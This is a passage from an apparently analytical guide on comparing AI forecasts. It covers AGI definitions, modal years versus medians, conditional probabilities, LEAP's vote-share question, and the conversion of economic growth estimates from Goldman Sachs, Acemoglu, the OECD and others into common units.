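| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests | Varies by test | Must pass the Turing test "reliably" | None | No | Capability, publicly announced | Developers; three people in a dispute |
| Metaculus, general AI | Four harder tests | Varies by test | Must pass the Turing test "reliably" | None | Yes, one assembly task | Capability, publicly announced | Metaculus staff judge the Turing test |
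| LEAP's AGI | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | No figure | Five times human labour | No | On sale | Majority of the panel |

For Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, a single system must pass a conversational Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns in sentences that need common sense, do well on SAT mathematics and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For its question on general AI, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio as well as text. It must also assemble a model car from written instructions, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews. Manifold, a prediction market, has a copy of the general AI question with the same criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

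A definition can change within one document. The body of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LEAP's AGI forecasts sets the human standard at the 90th percentile, limits cost, and requires the system to cover every occupation. A footnote instead describes a commercial system that beats "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which raises the human standard to the best and drops the other two requirements. A comparison should use the criteria in the body, which the institute gives as its definition.

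### Ordering by implication

Some definitions can be put in order without data. If every system that meets definition A also meets definition B, then B can't arrive after A. A consistent forecaster must therefore give B the same date as A or an earlier one, and must think B is at least as likely as A to have arrived by any given year.

| If this exists | Must this exist too? | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
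| HLMI | OpenAI's AGI | Yes | "Every task" includes the most valuable ones |
| HLMI | Automated coder | Yes | Coding is a task |
| HLMI | LEAP's AGI | No | The machines may not be on sale, and the panel may not agree |
| Metaculus general AI | Metaculus weakly general AI | Nearly | The harder tests don't include the Atari game |
| LEAP's AGI | OpenAI's AGI | It depends | Non-physical work may not be most of the economy |
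| LEAP's AGI | Automated coder | No | People may still do up to 10% of programmers' tasks |
| LEAP's AGI | Powerful AI | No | A 90th-percentile professional falls short of a Nobel laureate |
| Powerful AI | LEAP's AGI | No | "Most disciplines" may leave out some occupations, and there is no cost limit |

Only two of the eight answers are a plain yes. The Metaculus rules don't guarantee that a system that counts as general AI also counts as weakly general AI, although the names of the questions suggest it. A weakly general system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. A model trained on much of the internet could break that rule and still pass every test for general AI. Forecasters who assume that general AI includes weakly general AI are probably right in practice, but they are relying on the question's judges to be lenient.

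Whether LEAP's AGI would satisfy the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on how much of the economy's valuable work is done in non-physical occupations. LEAP's system handles at least 90 percent of the tasks in those occupations. If the tasks are equally valuable, the system does more than half of all valuable work only when non-physical occupations produce more than about 56 percent of the total, because 0.9 × 0.56 is just over 0.5. A forecaster can look up or estimate that share to decide whether to use the ordering of the two definitions.

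HLMI could be achieved without meeting either Metaculus target, because AI Impacts' definition allows a different machine for every task, while both Metaculus questions require one unified system.

When one definition is stricter than another, a forecast for the stricter one gives only a latest date for the looser one. For example, someone who gives HLMI an even chance by 2047 must give OpenAI's AGI at least an even chance by then, but their HLMI forecast doesn't show whether they expect it in 2030 or 2046.

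The rule also applies only within one person's forecasts. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median date for HLMI was 2061. Two years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed experts about a slightly easier target, AI that could do 99 percent of paid tasks as well as people, and the median was later, at 2068. The surveys had different respondents, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But the reversal shows that differences between the groups or the questionnaires can affect the median more than a small difference in definition.

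### Estimating a gap from people who answered both

When two targets can't be ordered, or when a limit is too loose to be useful, the next best evidence comes from people who forecast both. The right calculation is to subtract each person's earlier date from their later one and then take the median of those differences. Subtracting one group median from the other can give a different answer. Here are five imaginary forecasters:

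| Forecaster | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2027 | 2029 | 2 years |
| 2 | 2028 | 2038 | 10 years |
| 3 | 2029 | 2031 | 2 years |
| 4 | 2031 | 2034 | 3 years |
| 5 | 2036 | 2040 | 4 years |
| Median | 2029 | 2034 | 3 years |

The medians are five years apart, but the typical forecaster expects a gap of three years. To convert a sixth person's forecast of 2030 for weakly general AI, an analyst could add the middle range of the gaps, two to four years, and get 2032 to 2034. The analyst should label this result as their own calculation. They should also find out why forecaster 2 expects a ten-year gap. If the reason is slow progress in robotics, adding ten years may be better when converting forecasts from people who share that view.

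On Metaculus, the July 2026 medians were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for general AI, just over four years apart. This is the cruder kind of gap because it compares group medians, and the roughly 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters on the two questions aren't all the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided a similar problem when it measured how views of AI's impact had changed between two LEAP surveys, by comparing only the 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both.

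The gap between the Metaculus medians has also been shrinking. It was more than five and a half years at the end of October 2025, a year shorter in June 2026, and a little over three years by late October 2026.

| Date of the forecasts | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4 years 8 months |
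| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4 years 2 months |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

Converting a forecast with the October 2025 gap gives a date two and a half years later than converting it with the gap from a year afterwards. Analysts should therefore take the gap from forecasts made at about the same time as the one they are converting, and state when those forecasts were made.

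The gap between the two medians is also very uncertain. In October 2026, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. September 2026 had already passed, so some forecasters either think a qualifying system already exists and nobody has settled the question yet, or haven't updated their forecasts.

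Metaculus forecasters also estimate how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Their median was 28.1 months in October 2026. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for general AI. A superintelligent system should be able to pass the tests for general AI, so taken literally, these dates are in the wrong order.

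The discrepancy has innocent explanations. Only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, and adding medians doesn't generally give the median of the total. The middle half of the answers ran from about 8 to 117 months, and with such a long tail of slow outcomes, the true median date for superintelligence would probably be later than January 2030. Still, adding these medians would produce a timeline that few forecasters believe.

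### Sixty-nine years between two wordings

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reports forecasts of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labour. This 69-year gap is much larger than the one on Metaculus. AI Impacts defined full automation as when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

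Taken literally, the definitions don't explain any of the 69-year gap. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can do every occupation too. HLMI therefore implies full automation, and the date for full automation should be the same or earlier. This holds even though an occupation requires somebody to decide what to do next and fit the pieces together, because those are tasks as well.

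Convergence Analysis suspects that some respondents took "automation" to mean that employers had replaced their workers. But AI Impacts had told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". That instruction also counts against Sarma and colleagues' explanation that full automation requires deployment, though respondents may have ignored it. If they all ignored it and expected AI to spread as slowly as electricity did in American factories, at the slow end of the historical range, adoption would account for about 40 years of the gap. The remaining 29 years would still be roughly twice the ten to fifteen years by which other changes in framing can shift an estimate.

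The gap is also unstable. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median forecasts were 2060 for automating all tasks and 2164 for automating all occupations, 104 years apart. A year later, the gap was 35 years smaller. It's hard to think of anything researchers learned in 2023 that would bring the two dates so much closer together. A shift that large is more likely if respondents had barely thought about their answers.

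Measuring the disagreement in years also makes it look larger than it is. The researchers gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2027 and full automation a 10 percent chance by 2037, only ten years apart. After 2037, the forecast for full automation rises by about half a percentage point a year on average until it reaches 50 percent. At that rate, a change of ten percentage points in the forecast moves the median by about twenty years.

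Wording, including how respondents understood it, therefore probably explains most of the 69-year gap. A survey could measure this by showing some people only the question about tasks, some only the question about occupations, and others both definitions side by side. Suppose the first two groups' medians were 69 years apart, but people who saw both definitions typically gave dates 5 years apart. Then about 5 years of the gap would reflect a difference respondents still see after comparing the definitions, and about 64 would come from wording.

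Researchers disagree about how to report the two answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines them into one estimate, partly because separate results let people choose the one they prefer. It found that people had reported the HLMI figures far more widely than those for occupations. According to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, treating the questions as two versions of one gives a median of 2073. That corrects for selective quotation, but it only makes sense if respondents thought both questions were about capability. If half of them were forecasting adoption, 2073 combines forecasts of two different events. It is safer to publish both answers, 2047 and 2116, with the wording of each question.

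Both figures are now out of date. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until around 2054, but an AI seems to have solved one already. A comparison of recent opinion should take the medians for both HLMI and full automation from the newer survey. Comparing a new HLMI median with the old full automation median of 2116 would mix the change in opinion between surveys with the difference between the two definitions.

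### When to leave forecasts unconverted

Anthropic's forecast that powerful AI "could" arrive by late 2026 or 2027 and the LEAP experts' median of 2050 can't be converted into each other. Neither definition implies the other, so neither date sets a limit on the other. A conversion would need people who had forecast both targets, and it would also have to account for the difference between "could" and a median. The honest way to report the forecasts is side by side, each with its full definition, and without an average, because an average would give a date for a system that nobody has described.

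Even matched forecasts don't always justify a conversion. If the gaps between individuals' two forecasts range from 2 to 30 years, a converted date mostly reflects which gap the analyst chose. The same is true if the gap changes between surveys by more than the difference the analyst wants to explain. If people give the easier target a later date, as they did in AI Impacts' surveys, the analyst should find out how they understood the questions before using their answers for a conversion.

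Missing attributes are another reason to stop. OpenAI's charter has no cost limit and doesn't specify how much work is "most". An analyst who filled these gaps by assuming 80 percent of tasks at no more than human cost would be comparing LEAP's definition of AGI with their own, not OpenAI's. It's better to ask all the forecasters about one narrower target, such as the automated coder. If they aren't available, the table of attributes still shows where their definitions differ.

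## Matching dates and probabilities

Two forecasts of the same event, such as the arrival of an automated coder, can be hard to compare. One forecaster may name the year he thinks most likely, while another names the year by which she thinks the event has a 50 percent chance of happening. To compare them, an analyst has to put both statements on a cumulative probability curve, which gives a forecaster's probability that the event will have happened by each date. The curve never falls, and it doesn't have to reach 100 percent, because the event may never happen.

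Here is an imaginary forecaster's curve, written as a table:

| Period | Chance that the event happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 80% |
| 2041–2100 | 10% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

This forecaster could truthfully name four different years. The event is "possible by" 2026, because its chance of happening by then is 5 percent, not zero. It is "most likely in" 2027, the year the curve rises fastest. It is "50% by" 2030, because the curve passes 50 percent that May. And it is "expected in" 2035, if "expected" means the mathematical average, leaving out the 10 percent chance of "later or never". People also use "expected" to mean the median, or just that they think something will happen, so it is the hardest of the four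 phrases to place on a curve.

Each phrase gives only a small part of the curve. "Possible by 2026" means only that the probability isn't zero. This forecaster sees a 77 percent chance that the event won't have happened by the end of 2027, though "most likely in 2027" sounds confident. The median gives one exact point, but a second forecaster with the same median could see a 2 percent or a 45 percent chance of the event happening by the end of 2027. Anthropic's statement that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner" gives no date or probability, so it doesn't give any point on the curve.

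"By 2030" can mean by the start of the year or by the end. On this curve, the probability rises from 47 percent to 55 percent between those two dates.

### A modal year read as a median

Many readers of *AI 2027* mistook the modal year in its title for a median, the year by which an event is at least as likely as not to have happened. The scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI progress from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that 2027 was the authors' modal prediction and that their medians were later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had a median of 2028 for AGI when the scenario came out. His co-author Eli Lifland had medians of 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI.

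Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 two months before publication.

Both authors then pushed their medians for AGI back:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, several newspapers correctly reported that the forecasters had pushed back their timeline, but measured the delay from the wrong starting point. The project lists the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* among those that compared the old modal year, 2027, with a newer figure of a different kind. If a bare year means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and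 January 2026, but measuring from 2027 makes the change look like three and a half. Lifland's median moved by three and a half years, which looks like seven and a half when measured from 2027. The newspapers also implied that the new model's default output was Kokotajlo's view, when it used Lifland's settings.

The authors share some of the blame, since they concede that they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. Lifland was still relaxed about the distinction in August 2026. He said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that on the most important points the authors had tried to describe what they thought most likely, and that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode".

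*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which fits the direction of the revisions. But the January medians are out of date. In November 2026 Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* discussed a new update from the project towards shorter timelines. Zvi disagreed, putting the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at "under 50%", though not far under. This sets an upper limit on his probability for 2027, which is more information than a modal year would have given.

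The new model's output can also be misread as a median. By default, the model gave the date that results from setting every input to its median, which can differ considerably from the median of many simulated runs. Suppose a milestone requires two consecutive stages, and each takes 1 year with a probability of 40 percent, 2 years with 25 percent, or 10 years with 35 percent. The median for each stage is 2 years, so median inputs give a total of 4 years. But the chance that both stages take 2 years or less is only 42 percent (0.65 × 0.65), and the next shortest total is 11 years, so the median total is 11 years.

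A writer who chose the most likely length for each stage would finish the story in 2 years, which has a 16 percent chance of happening. Detailed scenarios tend to finish too early in this way, because their writers repeatedly choose a plausible next step and rarely include the long delay that will probably occur somewhere.

### Clark's two probabilities

Jack Clark gave probabilities for the same event by two dates, which is enough to estimate a median. In *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) put the chance that a frontier model can train its own successor by the end of 2028 at about 60 percent. That figure is Clark's own, since the essay contains the words "60%+" and came out three days before the Axios interview. He also wrote, "If you had to push me for a 2027 probability, I'd say 30%." He gave a lower figure for 2027 because he thought AI research needed some creativity,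 which AI had not yet shown "in a transformative and major way".

Clark's "2027 probability" most naturally means the chance that the event has happened by the end of 2027. On that reading, his probability is 30 percent at the start of 2028 and 60 percent at the end, so his median date falls in 2028. The simplest estimate assumes that the probability rises at a constant rate during the year. Reaching 50 percent requires 20 of the year's 30 points, which takes two-thirds of the year and puts the median at the end of August 2028.

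The other common method assumes a constant hazard, meaning that as long as the event hasn't happened, its chance of happening the next day stays the same. During 2028 the chance that the event has *not* happened drops from 70 to 40 percent. At a constant hazard it reaches 50 percent after ln(70/50) ÷ ln(70/40) = 0.60 of the year, in early August. The two methods differ by only about three weeks, so the choice hardly matters here.

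The wording matters more. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reported the figure as 30 percent "by 2027", which a reader could take to mean by the start of that year. Clark may also have meant the chance that it happens during 2027 alone. In that case, if he gave the rest of 2026 another 5 percent, the cumulative probability would be 35 percent by the end of 2027.

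| Meaning of the 30% | Median, straight line | Median, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | End of August 2028 | Early August 2028 |
| During 2027, with 5% more for 2026 | Early August 2028 | Mid-July 2028 |
| By the start of 2027 | End of April 2028 | Mid-March 2028 |

Reading it as the start of 2027 moves the median four to five months earlier. It would also mean that in May Clark gave the event a 30 percent chance of happening within eight months. He wrote in the same essay that he didn't expect it in 2026, so this reading is probably wrong. The plus sign in "60%+" has a smaller effect. If he meant 65 percent by the end of 2028, the median moves five or six weeks earlier.

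Both methods are much less reliable outside the range a forecaster has given. The straight line would take Clark's curve to 100 percent in spring 2030. But Clark wrote that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the current approach to AI probably has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. That implies the curve flattens after 2028.

One of Kokotajlo's early forecasts shows how widely estimates of a forecaster's median can vary. In 2018 he gave a 30 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. His median would be about 2055 if the cumulative probability rose in a straight line from 2018, or about 2061 if the hazard rate were constant. Lifland, reconstructing the history for the AI Futures Project, guessed that the median was 2070.

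In October 2026 Clark revised his forecast without giving a new percentage. He wrote that full recursive self-improvement was now "more likely" to become possible in 2027, where he had previously thought 2028 more likely (quoted in NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027*, 2026). Clark's own figures don't support NDTV's description of this as a year earlier than he had expected. In May he had given 30 percent to the period up to the end of 2027 and about the same to 2028, so the two were almost tied. Moving a single percentage point from 2028 to 2027 would change which year was more likely but shift his median by less than two weeks. He may have changed his mind by much more, but his statement doesn't establish that.

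The evidence he cited bears on his earlier doubt about creativity. It included recent mathematical results and TasteVal, a test of how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. On this test, the efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. According to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), the models didn't have to train a new AI or choose which problems to study, and the quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months. This evidence is a reason to raise the 2027 figure somewhat, but a weak reason to move the whole curve a year earlier.

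### A median with a condition attached

An analyst also has to convert the LEAP experts' median date of 2050 for AGI before putting it on a curve, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80 percent chance. On the same condition, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 removes the condition:

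| Date | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. The overall probability reaches 50 percent about halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057, seven years after the headline date. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives about a 40 percent chance by 2047.

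The size of this correction depends on how much doubt the condition removes. Two forecasters might both give 2050 as their median date for AGI if it arrives this century, while one thinks that arrival has a 20 percent chance and the other 95 percent. Their overall chances of AGI by 2050 are then 10 percent and 47.5 percent. Readers can't tell these forecasts apart if the conditional date is published without the probability of its condition.

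The figure of 40 percent is approximate, because it multiplies two panel medians that may come from different people. Here are two imaginary panels whose members gave exactly the same numbers in different combinations:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel A** | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| | 40% | 20% | 8% |
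| *Median* | *80%* | *50%* | *45%* |
| **Panel B** | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| *Median* | *80%* | *50%* | *20%* |

Multiplying the medians gives 40 percent for both panels, but the median overall chance is 45 percent in one and 20 percent in the other. People who are surer of AGI probably also expect it sooner, as in Panel A, which would make 40 percent a fair estimate for LEAP. The institute could find the actual figure by multiplying each expert's two answers and publishing the median result.

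### A share of votes reported as a probability

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the institute's first LEAP report, initially presented 23 percent as the probability of "rapid" progress by 2030, as opposed to slow or moderate progress. The experts had instead forecast the share of votes that "rapid" would receive, and a probability can't be calculated from that share.

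Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch. Another user, titotal, worked out its consequences and raised them with the institute. As titotal showed, the report had mixed up three quantities: the probability that progress will be rapid (in the main text), the probability that panelists will choose "rapid" (in a footnote), and the share of panelists who will choose it (in the questionnaire).

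These can differ widely even for someone who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, an expert thinks there is a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the expert gives the panel a 90 percent chance of recognising it. If it isn't, there is still a 20 percent chance that the panel will choose "rapid" by mistake. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

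So an expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance should give the panel's verdict a 36 percent chance.

Asking experts to forecast a share of votes adds a further complication, because the best answer depends on how the institute scores it. The example here uses the percentages from titotal's illustration but not the head counts, which don't match them. If progress is rapid, 90 percent of panelists would vote "rapid", and if it isn't, 20 percent would. The expert has to give one number for a share that will be either 90 or 20 percent. If the penalty is the square of the error, as it was in this survey, the best answer is the probability-weighted average, again 36 percent. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best answer is 20 percent, the more likely of the two outcomes. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

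Readers also can't work out what the experts believed from the published 23 percent. An expert who held this view of the panel and answered 23 percent would think rapid progress only 4 percent likely. An expert who expected a cautious panel, with 60 percent voting "rapid" if progress were rapid and 5 percent if it weren't, would give the same answer if they thought rapid progress 33 percent likely.

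Some respondents probably answered the wrong question. The descriptions of the three scenarios made the item three and a half pages long, and it did not repeat the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had misread it.

The institute corrected the wording but defended the question. It wants to measure the panel's accuracy, and a vote produces a number that can be scored even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that asking panelists to forecast other people's votes separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from the group's likely verdict. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report, because each of its five main findings had several pieces of evidence behind it.

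titotal accepted that the other findings stood, but replied that only a handful of the 18 questions concerned AI progress in general and that this one was the most likely to be quoted. On Karger's second point, titotal objected that a single answer can't separate an expert's view of AI from the same expert's view of the panel. The remedy titotal proposed was to ask first for the probability of each scenario, then for the probability that it will be the panel's most common choice. The institute could score the second answer in 2030, and readers would have the first in the meantime.

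The institute's case for a scoreable question is sound, but it doesn't explain why the survey left out the direct question. The correction also fixes only the wording. Nobody knows how many respondents gave a share of votes and how many gave a probability, so it's unclear where the 23 percent belongs on any curve. The 2026 AGI question largely avoids this problem because its 80 percent is the probability of an event, even though the event is a vote.

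### What a panel median hides

A panel's median can't show whether its members are unsure or whether they disagree. Two panels might, for example, forecast an event that will happen in either 2030 or 2060. In one, every member thinks the two dates are equally likely. In the other, half the members are certain of 2030 and half are certain of 2060. Averaging the members' curves gives the same result for both panels. But half the members of the second panel are badly wrong, and a reader would benefit from finding out what each half knows or assumes that the other doesn't.

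Murphy and colleagues found that experts' own uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in LEAP forecasts. A median can conceal large disagreements. For example, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but half the experts gave figures at least 21 points higher or lower.

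A summary figure can also change little over time while individual forecasts change a lot. In two surveys nine months apart, LEAP asked its panelists how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose by only 0.20 of a level. Among all the participants the Forecasting Research Institute matched across the two surveys, 15 percent raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by more than one level. Most of those large changes cancelled out in the average.

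The most common answer can instead exaggerate change. Superforecasters' average on the same question rose by 0.39 of a level, but the level they most often ranked as likeliest jumped from "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, to "technology of the century", such as electricity. An analyst comparing panels over time should therefore report the quartiles as well as the median and, where the same people answered twice, how many moved in each direction.

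## Matching forecasts of economic effects

Two forecasts can use the same definition of AI, date and probability but state the economic effects in different units. One economist may predict that AI will make the economy 7 percent larger, another that it will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a panel that it will assist with 18 percent of working hours. To tell which of them expects the largest effect, a reader has to convert the figures to one unit.

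### The units and how to convert them

The level of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. A forecast that AI will raise GDP by 7 percent compares an economy that has AI with the same economy without it. Growth is the rate at which GDP rises each year. If AI adds one percentage point to annual growth, a rate of 2 percent becomes 3 percent.

Labour productivity is GDP per hour worked. Total factor productivity compares output with both labour and capital, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), so it rises only when output grows by more than added labour and capital can explain. If a company buys computers and its staff produce more in the same hours, labour productivity rises, but total factor productivity rises only if the gain is larger than the cost of the computers would explain.

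Two other units measure work instead of output. The share of tasks exposed is the part of work that AI could do or speed up. The share of hours assisted is the part of working time in which people actually use it. A single survey can give very different figures for AI use. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the past week, but it assisted with only 6.3 percent of work hours and saved 2.2 percent of work hours.

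| From | To | What the conversion needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the level of output over a stated period | Points of growth a year | Arithmetic |
| GDP growth | Labour productivity growth | Arithmetic, if the forecaster also gives the growth in hours worked |
| Total factor productivity | Labour productivity | A model of how much firms invest |
| Share of tasks exposed | Output | A model of adoption, savings and the value of each task |
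| Share of hours assisted | Output | The gain per assisted hour, and a model of what people do with the time they save |

The yearly growth rate equivalent to a total rise over n years is the nth root of the ratio of the final level to the starting level, minus 1. A 7 percent rise over ten years is 1.07^(1/10) − 1, or 0.68 percent a year. Dividing the total rise by the number of years gives nearly the same answer for small rises but overstates the rate for large ones. An economy that doubles in ten years grows 7.2 percent a year, not 10.

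Converting total factor productivity is harder. In standard growth accounting, labour productivity growth equals growth in total factor productivity plus capital's share of income times the growth in capital per hour. If firms add no capital per hour, the two kinds of productivity grow equally fast. If capital grows as fast as output and its share of income is one third, labour productivity grows 1.5 times as fast as total factor productivity.

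### Two early estimates

In March 2023 Hatzius, Briggs and other economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could "eventually" raise annual world GDP by 7 percent. They also estimated that AI could add just under 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years "following widespread adoption", a period that didn't start in 2023. The summary of their note, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, gives the ten years for the productivity estimate, but people often spread the 7 percent over ten years instead, which gives about 0.7 points a year.

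The bank's regional figures don't fit 0.7 points a year either. According to Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, the bank expected effects similar to the American one in other rich economies, and 0.7 to 1.3 points a year in most emerging ones. Over ten years, that comes to about 16 percent in rich countries and 7 to 14 percent in most emerging ones. If all of these gains became output, world GDP would rise by well over 7 percent.

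Goldman Sachs was also much more cautious when it forecast actual growth. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reported that in October 2023 the bank added only 0.1 points to its euro area growth forecast for 2028, rising to 0.3 by 2034. The 1.5 points assume widespread adoption, so quoting them as the bank's growth forecast leaves out that condition.

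Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives an upper estimate of a 0.66 percent rise in total factor productivity over ten years, or just under 0.07 points a year. Goldman's estimate of 1.5 points a year is for labour productivity, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Acemoglu also estimated that AI would raise GDP by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. If hours worked don't change, labour productivity rises by the same amount, or 0.11 to 0.16 points a year. Goldman's estimate is then about nine to fourteen times as large as Acemoglu's. Comparing it with his total factor productivity figure instead gives a ratio of more than twenty, around twice as high.

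### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, made a forecast close to Acemoglu's. It projected that AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, as Karger and colleagues report. That works out to 0.15 percentage points a year until 2035 and about 0.05 points a year afterwards, for an average of 0.07 points a year over the fifty years.

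The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2025 that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. Even the bottom of that range is more than twice the Penn Wharton figure.

Karger and colleagues' survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), has to be converted differently because respondents were asked to forecast total growth, not AI's contribution to it. Their median forecast was 2.5 percent a year, while government agencies and private forecasters typically predict 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. The difference of 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points may not equal AI's contribution, because respondents may also have been more optimistic about immigration or investment, and the government and private forecasts may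 already include some effect from AI.

The survey's scenarios allow a better comparison. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists forecast growth of 3.5 percent by 2050, one point above the overall median of 2.5 percent. This one-point gap understates the difference between rapid progress and none, because the overall median already includes some chance of rapid progress. A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) instead compared the 3.5 percent with 2025's actual growth of 2.4 percent. The paper's abstract gives around 4 percent for experts as a whole.

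An economy growing at 3.5 percent a year for 25 years ends up 27 percent larger than one growing at 2.5 percent. The economists also expected labour-force participation to fall from 62 to 55 percent in the rapid scenario. That decline would slow workforce growth by about half a point a year, so output per worker would have to grow about half a point faster to produce the same economic growth.

Official bodies also publish conditional projections that can be mistaken for forecasts of AI's effect. According to the National Academies, the US Congressional Budget Office projected that if productivity growth were 0.5 percentage points above its baseline, the ratio of federal debt to GDP would be about 40 percent lower by 2052. The extra growth is an assumption, and it could come from any source, not just AI.

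### A company leader's figure

Murphy and colleagues write that company leaders forecast AI that will "supercharge GDP growth by the 2030s". Their evidence is a 2024 sentence in which Amodei called 20 percent annual growth in the developing world a "dream scenario" and "perhaps a goal to aim for". He was describing a goal rather than making a prediction, and the sentence doesn't cover the United States.

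An economy growing 20 percent a year doubles in under four years and is six times as large after ten. If developing countries would otherwise grow at 4 percent, AI would have to add 16 percentage points a year, about twelve times the top of Goldman's range for emerging economies. The claim in Anthropic's prospectus that AI will transform every sector can't be compared this way because it includes no growth figure.

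| Forecast | As published | Effect of AI in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, world, 2023 | GDP 7% higher "eventually" | 0.7 if it takes ten years |
| Goldman Sachs, US, 2023 | Labour productivity growth up just under 1.5 points, after widespread adoption | Just under 1.5 |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Total factor productivity up at most 0.66% in ten years | Under 0.07 |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | GDP up 1.1–1.6% in ten years | 0.11–0.16 |
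| Penn Wharton, 2025 | GDP up 1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 |
| OECD, 2025 | Labour productivity growth up 0.4–1.3 points | 0.4–1.3 |
| Economists, rapid scenario, 2026 | GDP growth of 3.5% | At least 1.0 |
| Amodei's "dream scenario", 2024 | GDP growth of 20% in the developing world | 16 if growth would otherwise be 4% |

### Where the remaining gap comes from

Most of the gap remains after conversion. Acemoglu's model of automation reduces to a short formula, as *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out. The rise in total factor productivity equals the share of GDP from tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Here it is with invented inputs:

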